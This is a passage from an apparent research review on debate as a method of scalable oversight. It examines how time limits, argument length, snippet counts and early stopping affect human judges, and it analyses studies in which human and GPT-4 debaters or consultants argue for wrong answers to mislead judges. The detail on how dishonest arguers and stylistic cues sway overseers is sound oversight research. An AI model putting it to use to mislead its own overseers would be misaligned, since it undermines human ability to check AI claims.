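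Tamayo and colleagues expected the missing effect to appear under time pressure. In a second experiment, 135 students wrote two or six reasons in favour of each headline, some with only 20 seconds per reason. Neither the number of reasons nor the time limit significantly affected credibility, and the limit did not significantly change the effect of the number of reasons (interaction of 0.24 points, p = 0.56).

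This null result has a wide margin of error. The standard error of the interaction was 0.42, so the data are compatible with an interaction of about −0.6 to 1.1 points, and the upper end is almost as large as the effect of arguing for or against a headline. The students found it hard to write even two reasons (median difficulty 6.67 out of 9), so few of them can have felt much ease. The time limit applied only to writing, and every student had at least 30 seconds to look at the headline first, so the experiment didn't test hurried reading.

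### Biases that need time to develop

Some biases depend on comparisons that a hurried person may never make. In the attraction effect, for example, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, illustrate this with a choice between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. Adding a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and prize, leads more people to choose the first gamble. Adding a 62% chance of $13 instead, which is worse than the second gamble in both respects, leads more people to choose the second. In the study that used these gambles, about 20% of choices switched in this way. A related bias, the compromise effect, makes an option more popular when a new option puts it in the middle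 of the range.

Howes and colleagues' model predicts that such effects shrink as time pressure increases. In their model, a person roughly calculates each gamble's value, forms a rough impression of which chances and prizes are larger, and picks the gamble that seems best given both. An older theory that they review, multialternative decision field theory, suggests why time would matter. In that theory, attention moves back and forth between the options, and preferences build up from the comparisons. The longer the person deliberates, the worse the inferior gamble looks, and the similar but better gamble benefits most from the contrast. Someone who stops early has made fewer comparisons, so the inferior gamble has had less chance to influence the choice.

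The same could apply to some forms of persuasion. A debater might mention a third answer that is clearly worse than his own to make his own look better. This works only on a judge who takes the time to compare the two answers. A misleading argument with several steps may have no effect on a judge who doesn't follow it to the end.

Other reasoning errors don't seem to depend on how much time people have. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, taught people simple systems of causes and effects and asked them to estimate probabilities within 6, 9 or 20 seconds. One common error is to lower the estimate for one possible cause too little after learning that another was present. For example, if a friend has a headache that could come from alcohol or flu, learning that she drank last night should make flu seem less likely. Shorter deadlines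 made people's estimates less accurate overall and moved them towards the middle of the scale, but did not make this error worse. They also did not worsen another error, in which people treat information as relevant after learning something that makes it irrelevant.

The move towards the middle matters when judges report probabilities, as Michael and colleagues' judges did. Hurried judges who hedge will shift less in response to polish, as will those who guess, so both will seem to rely less on style. Judging more simply can even improve decisions. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), time pressure made people predict the more likely outcome more often, which was the better strategy.

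### Dropping people who miss the deadline

In studies with time limits, dropping participants who answer late can create an effect that isn't there. Suppose half of the participants decide fast and have a reliance on style of 30 points, while the other half decide slowly and have a reliance of 10. In this example, a deadline changes neither figure, but the slow half always miss it. The group without a deadline then averages 20 points. If the researchers drop everyone who was late, the group with a deadline averages 30, so the deadline seems to have increased reliance by half. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but dropping the slow people from only one of them made them different.

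Dropping people who run out of time can instead hide an increase in reliance on style, if they are the people most easily swayed by it. Researchers can avoid both errors by recording late answers and analysing everyone in the group to which they were assigned. This analysis includes people who ignored the limit, so it may understate the limit's effect on those who obey it. Reporting the results with and without late answers therefore helps, as does choosing a limit that few people miss.

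Sultan and colleagues excluded late answers, which made up only 2% of the hurried group's trials. Even if all of these had been correct, the group's accuracy would have risen by only about half a percentage point, far less than the gap between the hurried and unhurried groups, so the exclusions can't explain the main finding.

Gong and colleagues excluded any student who missed more than a quarter of the timed trials. They lost four of 30 students in the first experiment and six of 30 in the second, because of missed trials or problems with the eye tracker. Each remaining student took part with and without the time limit, so the exclusions could not make the two conditions differ in who was tested. But the results describe people who can usually choose within a second, and even they could have missed many of the harder trials.

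Excluding people for inaccurate answers, like excluding them for lateness, can cause problems. In Kolvoort and colleagues' first experiment, participants missed only 19 deadlines in total, but the researchers excluded 15 of the 41 because their estimates were off by more than 18 percentage points on average. They had set this rule in advance to remove people who were guessing or had misunderstood the task. But two thirds of the trials had a 6- or 9-second limit, so the rule could also remove those who understood the task and did badly only when rushed, the people a study of time pressure most needs to keep.

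### From headlines to long arguments

One possible explanation for these results is that time pressure strengthens cues people notice at once and weakens those that take time to register. People quickly notice a city's name or the wording of two short options on a screen, but a decoy works only if they compare it with the other options. The pattern has exceptions. An anchor is a single number, which should also be quick to notice, but it did not gain influence in Röseler and colleagues' fourth study. The explanation was also formed after the results were known, so it needs to be tested in an experiment that first measures how quickly people notice each cue and then tests how a deadline changes its effect.

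A deadline could increase reliance on style in two ways, and the results on short messages bear mostly on one of them, a switch to simpler rules. A person can usually read a whole headline in 6 seconds. If hurry regularly made people switch to simpler rules, they should have relied more on cues such as familiarity, even though they had read everything. Instead, they relied on familiarity less. This is evidence against a general switch, at least under mild pressure, although the framing experiment leaves open that a 1-second limit causes one.

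Time limits can also make judges miss content, but experiments with headlines have tested this much less, because people read nearly all of a headline. A judge with 90 seconds for a long story has to leave most of it unread, however well he or she thinks.

Order can also matter for another reason when arguments are long. In Gong and colleagues' second experiment, both options were short enough to take in at a glance, and the first still had an advantage under the time limit. A judge who reads two long arguments in order may run out of time halfway through the second. That would favor the first debater even if the judge had no tendency to freeze on early information.

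## What happened in debate experiments that put human judges on a clock?

Two experiments from 2022 gave human judges a long story, opposing arguments about it and a deadline. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate in either experiment. In the first, judges chose longer arguments slightly more often, but neither experiment tested whether a shorter deadline strengthens this preference.

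### Ninety seconds with a story

In the first experiment, a single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, each side made one argument and never replied to the other. Fourteen freelance writers read stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotations from the story, called snippets, of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned $0.10 each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

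The time limit was meant to keep judges from reading the whole story. Bowman (2022), writing for the team in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, explained that limited reading time was a substitute for limited expertise. Each story takes about 20 minutes to read, so a judge with 90 seconds knows far less about it than the writers do. The limit therefore withheld content from the judges as well as hurrying them, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

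The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and both answers for as long as they liked before starting the timer, which gave them 90 seconds in all three conditions. In the first condition they then saw only the story. The second added both sides' snippets, and the third added the arguments as well. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. Judges alternated between conditions but never saw the same question in more than one.

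Judges did best with the story and snippets, and worst with the story alone. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best distractor. Accuracy on these questions was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and snippets, and 71.7% with the story, snippets and arguments. Judges were also less accurate with the arguments than with just the story and snippets in the other two groups of questions, by about 3 points in one group and 5 in the other.

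The snippets were already part of the debate, because each side had picked them to support its answer. Judges who saw only snippets had therefore seen both sides' evidence. The prose the writers added around them did not help. Compared with the story alone, snippets and arguments together raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points, depending on the group of questions.

The judges paid some attention to what they read. About a tenth of the tasks were attention checks. In the conditions with snippets, a check paired the wrong answer with snippets or an argument from a different question about the same story. The median judge got 89% of the checks right, but noticing that an argument is about something else is much easier than noticing that it is misleading.

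### Time to spare

Judges typically finished early whether they had arguments (a median of 57 seconds), snippets (54 seconds) or the story alone (69 seconds). Two arguments can add up to 1,000 characters of reading, yet the median time with arguments was only three seconds longer than with snippets. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments or read them instead of something else.

The pay gave judges a reason to stop early, because anyone with many questions left could earn more by being quick than by being careful. At 71.7% accuracy, a judge earned about $0.44 per question, including the bonus for correct answers. At 57 seconds per question, that comes to almost $28 an hour, excluding time spent reading the question. A judge who used all 90 seconds and never made a mistake would have earned $22 an hour. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate, but comparing slow judges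 with fast ones is weak evidence about the effect of time.

Parrish and colleagues also varied the time limit in a pilot with a smaller group of judges. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Several judges said this was too short to read the arguments, so half the questions in the second round had a 90-second limit. In the third round, half the questions had a 90-second limit and half had a 120-second limit.

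Parrish and colleagues write in their discussion that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference", and that judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. In the appendix, they write that the small gains from longer limits were clearest among judges who had only the story. Both can be true if extra time helped people search the story but did little for people who already had snippets and arguments. Parrish and colleagues conclude that a lack of time to read the arguments probably did not hold judges back.

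This is the closest any debate study with a clock comes to testing the effect of time directly, but the test was weak. People could join the pilot only if they did well enough in a timed round of judging, which would have excluded some of those who judge badly when hurried. Comparing 60 seconds with 120 also means comparing early rounds with later ones, when the judges had practised and the writers had received feedback. The fairest comparisons are within a round, between 60 and 90 seconds and between 90 and 120. The first is more informative because half of the judgments with arguments in the main study took longer than 57 seconds, so a 60-second limit would probably have interrupted close to half of them, while few people may have wanted more than 90. Parrish and colleagues also acknowledge that even 120 seconds may have been too short.

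### Longer arguments and more snippets

The study by Parrish and colleagues contains some direct evidence about presentation. For every 10 extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported (p = 0.001), relative to how often judges with only the story chose that answer. A plausible answer might be easier to write about, and would then attract both longer arguments and more votes. Judges who never saw the arguments would favour such an answer too, so subtracting their choices removes this part of the effect.

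Argument length had a small effect on judges' choices. An argument of 500 characters has about 85 words, so a lead of 20 words is fairly large. If the lengths of the two arguments were unrelated, moving a 20-word lead from one side to the other would shift choices by about 5 points. This is an upper estimate of how much judges relied on length as a style cue, because nobody padded the arguments with empty words, and a writer can use 20 more words to give another reason or explain why a quotation matters. Some judges ignored the arguments, so their choices can't have depended on length, and the effect on the rest was probably a little larger than the average.

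Arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length, so the accuracy figures could not have shown whether judges were choosing answers based on argument length.

The number of snippets had a larger effect. Each extra snippet for an answer made judges 4.2 points more likely to choose it when they also had the arguments, and 2.8 points more likely when they had only the snippets. Snippets are evidence, since they are verbatim quotations that the judge can look up in the story, and three relevant quotations may well support an answer better than one. But a judge can also count snippets without reading them and assume that the side with more is better prepared, in which case the number works as a style cue. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding irrelevant quotations. If judges still moved towards the side with more snippets, they would be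 responding to the number rather than the content.

The difference between 4.2 and 2.8 points is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Writers had to refer to their snippets by number, so an argument with three snippets both explained how each one supported the answer and looked better documented. Parrish and colleagues tested each figure against judges who had only the story, but did not report a test of one figure against the other.

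They also looked for persuasive vocabulary and found none. The most common words in correct arguments were the same ("earth", "time", "people", "ship" and "planet") whether none or all three of the judges had chosen the argument. They also searched for words that distinguished effective arguments from ineffective ones and found no clear trend. We can infer little from this about confidence or fluency, which depend on more than single words.

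These effects can't show whether time pressure makes judges rely more on either length or the number of snippets, because the estimates come from the main study, where every judge had the same 90 seconds. The limit varied only in the pilot, for which Parrish and colleagues reported how accuracy changed with the limit, but not how the influence of length did.

### Five minutes and a counter-argument

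In a real debate, each side can rebut the other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore reused arguments from the first study and hired writers to add a counter-argument to each.

One question in this study is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the correct answer is that the argument for it is "deceptive" because it leaves out the masters' ill intent. The judge can check the first objection by searching the story. The second may be right about the masters' intent, but that would not make them bounty hunters.

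The researchers based the time limit on how long people took at their own pace. In a pilot, 32 freelancers first judged each question from the snippets, with or without the arguments, without the story or a deadline. They judged again after the second round of material, and a third time with the story open for up to five minutes. The median times for the 16 more accurate judges, who went on to take part in the main experiment, were 73, 56 and 117 seconds. A quarter of the first judgments took longer than 101 seconds, and a quarter of the judgments with the story took longer than 195. These two figures add up to just under five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment in the main experiment.

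Judges answered on a seven-point slider that ran from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with abstaining in the middle. Under the first payment scheme, which Parrish and colleagues call "simple", abstaining earned $0.15. A fully confident answer earned $0.60 if it was right and lost $0.60 if it was wrong, with smaller gains and losses for less confident answers. With these amounts, judges would earn the most on average by abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure, and by claiming full confidence only if they were at least 70% sure.

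The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Some said they disliked looking indecisive, or thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers then introduced a stricter payment scheme, in which abstaining earned $0.20 and a fully confident answer earned $0.45 if right or cost $0.55 if wrong. Under this scheme, judges could expect to earn the most by abstaining when they were less than 75% sure and claiming full confidence only when they were at least 85% sure. The researchers also told them that abstaining was far better than answering incorrectly.

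In the table below, judges made their first judgment after the initial arguments and their second after the counter-arguments. In the rows without arguments, judges had the story and the snippets. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| Scheme | Judgment | Arguments | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
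| Simple | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Simple | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Simple | Second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Stricter | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Stricter | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Stricter | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Stricter | Second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Under the simple scheme, judges were 2 to 3 points less likely to be correct with arguments than without them, but the difference was not significant. When abstentions were excluded, neither the arguments, the second round nor the payment scheme had a significant effect on accuracy. Based on its degrees of freedom, the analysis seems to have included only 13 judges, so it could easily have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction.

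Arguments also seemed to change which errors judges made. Under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were confidently wrong more often than judges without them, and confidently right less often. Under the stricter scheme, judges with arguments were confidently wrong slightly less often. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake. But in their analysis of the full seven-point scale, only the payment scheme had a significant effect, so the pattern for arguments may be due to chance.

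The stricter payment scheme resembles a higher sufficiency threshold, which should make judges work harder. But judges in this experiment could also abstain, and abstentions roughly tripled. The scheme changed partway through, after a survey and a reminder about abstaining, so practice and instructions may have contributed as much as the money did. The result is not good evidence that higher stakes make judges read arguments more carefully.

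### Explanations for the null results

Lack of time is the obvious explanation, and Bowman gives it some weight. He says that one of the two arguments is usually quite misleading, and that readers couldn't reliably tell which under the 90-second limit. He adds that single-turn debate needs an extremely careful judge, and that such judges are hard to get under a deadline.

The reading times from the two-turn pilot support him to some extent. Capable judges with no deadline spent a median of 73 seconds on the first round of material, before seeing the story, and a quarter spent more than 101 seconds. The typical judge in the single-turn study spent only 57 seconds on the arguments, the snippets and the story together. The researchers recruited, selected and paid the two groups differently, so the deadline may not explain the gap, but the single-turn judges had clearly not studied everything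 in front of them.

However, the arguments were not useful to judges with a five-minute limit either. These judges had time to read everything the debaters had written and still look things up, so it is unlikely that judges only needed another minute to read the arguments properly. They could not read the whole story, though, so a shortage of time may still have mattered for the hardest questions.

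Parrish and colleagues had also suspected that the arguments failed because they were independent, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the misleading one. The second experiment tested this by adding counter-arguments, which brought no visible benefit. Under the simple scheme, accuracy went from 72.8% to 72.2%. Under the stricter scheme, it rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw no arguments. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. When members of the team reviewed a sample of the counter-arguments, they rated them above 7 out of 10 on average and found that 85% to 90% clearly responded to the argument they were attacking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar result for language-model judges on code and logic tasks, where removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference.

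A single exchange may still be too little. Michael and colleagues point out that a debater who knows the debate will end after one refutation never has to defend that refutation. In an open-ended debate, the opponent may always get another turn, which discourages lying from the start. But debates don't have to be open-ended in every setting. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% before reading a fixed-length debate to 57.6% after it.

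Judges' mistrust of the arguments is another possible explanation. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey after the single-turn study, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading. The remaining answers were unclear. Ignoring the arguments is reasonable when at least one of them must be misleading, and it would make the condition with arguments resemble the one with only snippets. But judges who said they used the arguments were no more accurate than the others in the condition with arguments, which suggests that the arguments didn't help them. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Accuracy rose by about 4 points as judges completed more tasks, but by a similar amount whether or not they saw arguments, so practice doesn't seem to have taught them to recognise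 misleading arguments.

Michael and colleagues propose another explanation, that judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters and so pay little attention to the arguments. Access to the story also makes it harder to show that debate improves accuracy, because judges can use the text without hearing a debate. In both of Parrish and colleagues' studies, judges without arguments had the full text and both sides' best quotations, and in the second they were right on 81% of the questions they answered under the simple scheme. A judge with no text depends on the debaters for all the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without help.

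Judges' access to the story and the snippets probably explains more of the null results than the deadline does. Arguments remained unhelpful when judges had more time, and they have helped in later studies where judges could not read the text. This explanation is not settled, because the later studies also changed the length of the debates, the judges and sometimes the subject matter. Judges did pay some attention to the arguments, since the length of an argument affected their choices.

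The questions may also have limited what debate could do. When Parrish and colleagues reviewed the sample of arguments, they found that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers could be defended to some extent. A debater can't refute a reading that is only slightly worse than the correct one. More time would then help the judge little, and even a judge who reads everything might decide based on tone.

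### Style in the two studies

Neither study changed the style of an argument while keeping its content the same, so neither measured reliance on style. In the balanced design described earlier, an accuracy of 72% is compatible with any reliance from 0 to 56 points.

The two-turn study suggests that judges may use cues even when they aren't hurried. Two of the three judgments in its pilot had no deadline, and several judges said in a survey afterward that they had chosen the option with the more detailed answers. Parrish and colleagues call this pattern potentially misleading. But detail is partly content rather than style, and a few survey comments can't show how strong the habit was or whether a deadline would have changed it.

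The two studies share many first-round arguments, which judges read under a 90-second limit in one study and a five-minute limit in the other. An analyst could use the existing judgments to estimate how strongly the length of these arguments influenced choices under each limit. However, the second study's judges were a small, carefully selected group, so a difference between the studies might reflect who the judges were. The earlier pilot's second round avoids this problem because the same group judged both its 60-second and 90-second halves.

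## What happens when human judges decide for themselves when to stop?

Judges can stop too soon even when nobody hurries them. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could think about each round for as long as they liked and end the session when they chose. They did better with debate than with consultancy, but about a third of their mistakes in debates came after they had stopped early. Two later studies fixed the number of rounds. None of the three studies varied how much time judges had or measured reliance on style.

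### The price of another round

Nineteen people at New York University, most of them undergraduates from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story. In each round, both debaters could write up to 750 characters, up to 250 of them quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge then commented or asked questions, gave a probability for each answer, and either stopped or accepted a penalty for another round. Judges saw neither debater's speech until both had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

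Recall that the judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, with p the final probability on the correct answer and t the number of extra rounds. Suppose a judge believes that answer A has a probability q of being correct, and says so. Before the penalty, the score she can expect is

q log₂(q) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is the negative of her remaining uncertainty in bits. Her uncertainty is 1 bit at 50% confidence, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Another round takes 0.05 points off her score, so it raises her expected score only if she expects it to reduce her uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits.

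Another round is often most worthwhile when it might change the judge's mind. Suppose she is 90% sure and thinks the next rebuttal has a one-in-six chance of lowering her confidence to 50%, but will otherwise raise it to 98%. Her expected uncertainty falls from 0.47 to 0.28 bits, a reduction more than three times the 0.05-bit penalty for another round. If she expects to stay near 90% whatever the debaters write, she should stop. She should also stop if she is more than about 99.4% sure, because she then has less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty left to remove.

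Michael and colleagues deliberately set a low penalty for each extra round. They calculated that a judge at 90% confidence would come out ahead if another round raised her confidence by just 2 percentage points. By contrast, a judge who put 99% on the wrong answer scored −6.6 before the penalty, about as many points as she would have lost for 130 extra rounds. The points counted only toward a leaderboard, so an extra round took effort but cost judges no money.

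### Rounds that paid and rounds that didn't

In some sessions of the experiment, GPT-4, a language model, replaced the human debaters or consultant. In the table, bits per round measures how much the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer rose, on the same logarithmic scale as the score.

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Bits per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
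| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only setting in which an average round improved judges' scores by more than the penalty for taking it. In the other settings, judges would have scored higher by giving each answer 50% and stopping immediately, which earns a score of −1. The 10-point difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was just significant (p = 0.04) and remained so after adjusting for differences between judges (p = 0.049).

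The low scores are only partly due to the penalty for extra rounds, which is the explanation Michael and colleagues give. In human consultancy, the penalty for four rounds was 0.20 points, so the average score would have been about −1.04 without it. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83. The actual judges did worse because they were sometimes confident when they were wrong.

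So judges who could stop whenever they liked stayed longest in the least informative sessions. Human consultants even quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did (402 characters against 362), but a dishonest consultant could choose passages that supported the wrong answer. The researchers later advised judges of GPT-4 sessions to consider ending an uninformative session with low confidence.

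The 0.09 bits per round is an average over the rounds judges saw, so it doesn't show that they should have continued the human debates for longer. That depends on how much the next round would have added. If most of the information came in the opening statements, a third or fourth round might not have added enough to justify continuing.

In one of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues picked as illustrations, a second round changed which answer the judge favored. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer and complained that the honest debater's evidence didn't mention arms, although it did. After the second round, the judge admitted the oversight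 and moved to 60% for the correct answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99%. The two extra rounds took 0.10 points off the judge's score and added about 1.7.

Another session on the same question was a consultancy in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. The judge asked for evidence for the other side, then for the first 500 characters of the story, then for the last 500. After 11 turns from the consultant, the judge gave up, assigning the wrong answer a 60% probability.

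Michael and colleagues report the number of rounds but not the time in minutes. The number of rounds is a poor guide to how long a judge spent thinking, because sessions could evidently stretch over days. In one debate, the judge apologised for an oversight "last week".

### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. The counts in brackets are approximate and assume 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, totals that fit the percentages they report.

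| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Judge gave too much weight to the honest debater's style | 13% (3) | 8% (2) |
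| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |

The categories overlap, so one verdict can count in several rows. A judge might miss a clear argument, follow a false intuition and stop after one round, all in the same debate. The counts are also small, and the difference between six early stops and two may be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.14).

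Stopping after one round seems more dangerous in a debate than in a consultancy, where there is no opponent whose reply the judge could miss. Debaters give their opening statements simultaneously, so a judge who stops there has in effect judged a single-turn debate.

The table leaves out correct verdicts, so it does not show how much early stopping raises the risk of error. If judges also stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got right, early stopping was not associated with error. Judges also chose when to stop, so a hard or misleading question could have caused both the early stop and the mistake.

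The same gap affects the two rows about style. If no verdict appears in both rows, style contributed to five wrong verdicts in debates and four in consultancies, or 3% to 4% of all sessions. But relying on style also produces correct verdicts when the honest side is more polished, and nobody counted those. The labels also depend on what a reader can detect in a transcript, and a judge swayed by a fluent paragraph may sincerely write that the evidence was better.

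Judges and debaters noticed at least one such cue, a cooperative manner. In feedback sessions, the group advised judges not to believe a debater just because the debater engaged with them, and noted that a dishonest consultant could benefit from seeming compliant, especially when the judge grew suspicious. Unlike length, a cooperative manner may become more persuasive over several rounds, so continuing for longer doesn't necessarily protect a judge from it.

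### Did the judges who stopped early follow style?

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the scoring rule didn't count. Overconfidence may also have contributed, because an overconfident judge underestimates the value of another round. When judges were at least 95% sure in human debates, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who is 95% sure thinks she has 0.29 bits of uncertainty left, but if her real chance of being right is 88%, she actually has 0.53 bits.

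A polished opening statement could make this worse by making judges confident enough to stop before anyone has challenged it, as the sufficiency principle implies. If so, judges who stop after one round should follow style more often than those who continue.

Nobody has tested this prediction on these debates. Michael and colleagues don't report how many of the early stops also carried one of the style labels, and with only six early stops, the overlap would be weak evidence. Because judges gave a probability after every round, a better analysis could use all 154 human debates to check whether the side with the longer or more confident opening statement gained more support after one round, and whether judges who leaned toward that side stopped sooner. Since good debaters may write both better and more confidently, only an experiment that changed the style alone could show whether style was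 the cause.

### Three compulsory rounds

The human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) could not stop early. The researchers fixed every debate and consultancy at three rounds, partly because Michael and colleagues' judges had ended sessions too soon. Both protocols limited transcripts to 900 words, with up to 150 words per argument for each debater and 300 for a consultant. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultant. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one.

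Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Both protocols had the same number of rounds and the same word limit, so the amount of reading probably does not explain the difference. Judges who could comment between rounds were as accurate as those who read a finished debate, so control over the conversation apparently did not help.

The judges seem to have taken their time. The study collected 6,476 human judgments in over a thousand hours, or roughly nine minutes each. That average covers training, pilot experiments and the main test, and some of those sessions involved writing questions to the debaters. Still, a person can read 900 words in about four minutes, so the typical judge probably wasn't short of time.

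In one pilot experiment, the researchers compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Across all the experiments up to and including the main test, accuracy in debates without judge comments stayed between 86% and 92%. Judges who could read at their own pace were therefore not obviously less accurate with longer arguments. The researchers lengthened both sides' arguments together, so the comparison can't show whether judges preferred the longer of two arguments.

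Judges were still sometimes careless when they could not stop early. The researchers blamed inattentiveness for 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates, including cases where judges misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. The most common cause, at 67%, was that the honest debater chose poor quotations. The list of causes has no category for rhetoric or style, so the results are not evidence that judges ignored them.

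Sixteen of the 21 judges answered a survey partway through the project. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. Perhaps the judges were patient by nature, or perhaps people postpone a decision when they know two more rounds are coming. Most (81%) said they relied mainly on quotations, but judges may not know what influences them, so their answers are weak evidence about the influence of style.

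### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. People are more likely to have views about COVID-19 than about an old science-fiction story. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The study also covers claims about the climate, but only language models judged those.

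Each session had three fixed rounds and took about 11 minutes on average. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and after each round the judge had to write at least 50 characters of feedback, about a sentence. This makes it harder to click through without reading, although a judge can write a sentence without understanding much.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% afterwards. With consultancy, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views, who finished at 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69% and 64%, a difference that was not significant.

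Part of the overall 10-point difference may come from who judged the debates. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial accuracy was only 1.8 points higher, so they started out little better informed, but careful readers may learn more from any set of arguments.

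Rahman and colleagues also removed sessions that took an abnormally short time. This is sensible for comparing debate with consultancy among people who do the task properly, but it removes the judges who hurried, whose reliance on style is in question here.

Two language models classified the persuasion strategies in the arguments. Conflicting evidence was used as a strategy in about two thirds of the debates, while appeals to empathy and attempts to build rapport were rare, so the judges saw little emotional rhetoric. The classification didn't cover length, fluency or confidence, which can accompany any kind of argument.

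### Why the timed and untimed studies are hard to compare

Debate helped in all three of these studies, whereas arguments did not help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study, who had a time limit. The time limit may explain this difference, but the studies differ in many other ways, several of which could produce the same result.

Access to the text is probably the most important difference. The timed judges could search the story themselves, but the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates saw only the quotations that debaters chose, on average 3.5% of the story.

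The studies also compared debate with different alternatives. The timed studies compared it with giving judges good quotations from both sides but no arguments, while the later studies compared it with consultancy. Even if judges had the same amount of time in both comparisons, debate could easily beat an unreliable consultant and still add nothing to good quotations.

The judges' preparation also differed. Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study used crowdworkers who had passed a reading test. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters who also argued cases in the same experiment, learned the correct answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. Trained judges might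 be more accurate with or without a deadline, and they might also rely less on style.

Debater skill also differed. Freelancers wrote the arguments in the timed studies, whereas Michael and colleagues used mostly competitive debaters. When GPT-4 argued instead, their judges had as much time as before but did no better with debate than with consultancy, so plenty of time is not enough to make debate useful.

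The later studies show that debate can work with language models as debaters, without questions from the judge, and with a fixed number of rounds. But judges in all three studies had no direct access to the sources and no tight deadline, and the researchers had trained or screened many of them. Comparing published accuracy figures cannot separate the effects of these conditions.

Researchers could isolate the effect of time by giving the same finished 900-word debate transcripts to comparable judges, randomly assigning some to a three-minute limit and others to no limit. If they also prepared two versions of each debate, with a different side's wording polished in each, they could see whether the limit changes accuracy, reliance on style or both.

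### Requiring another round

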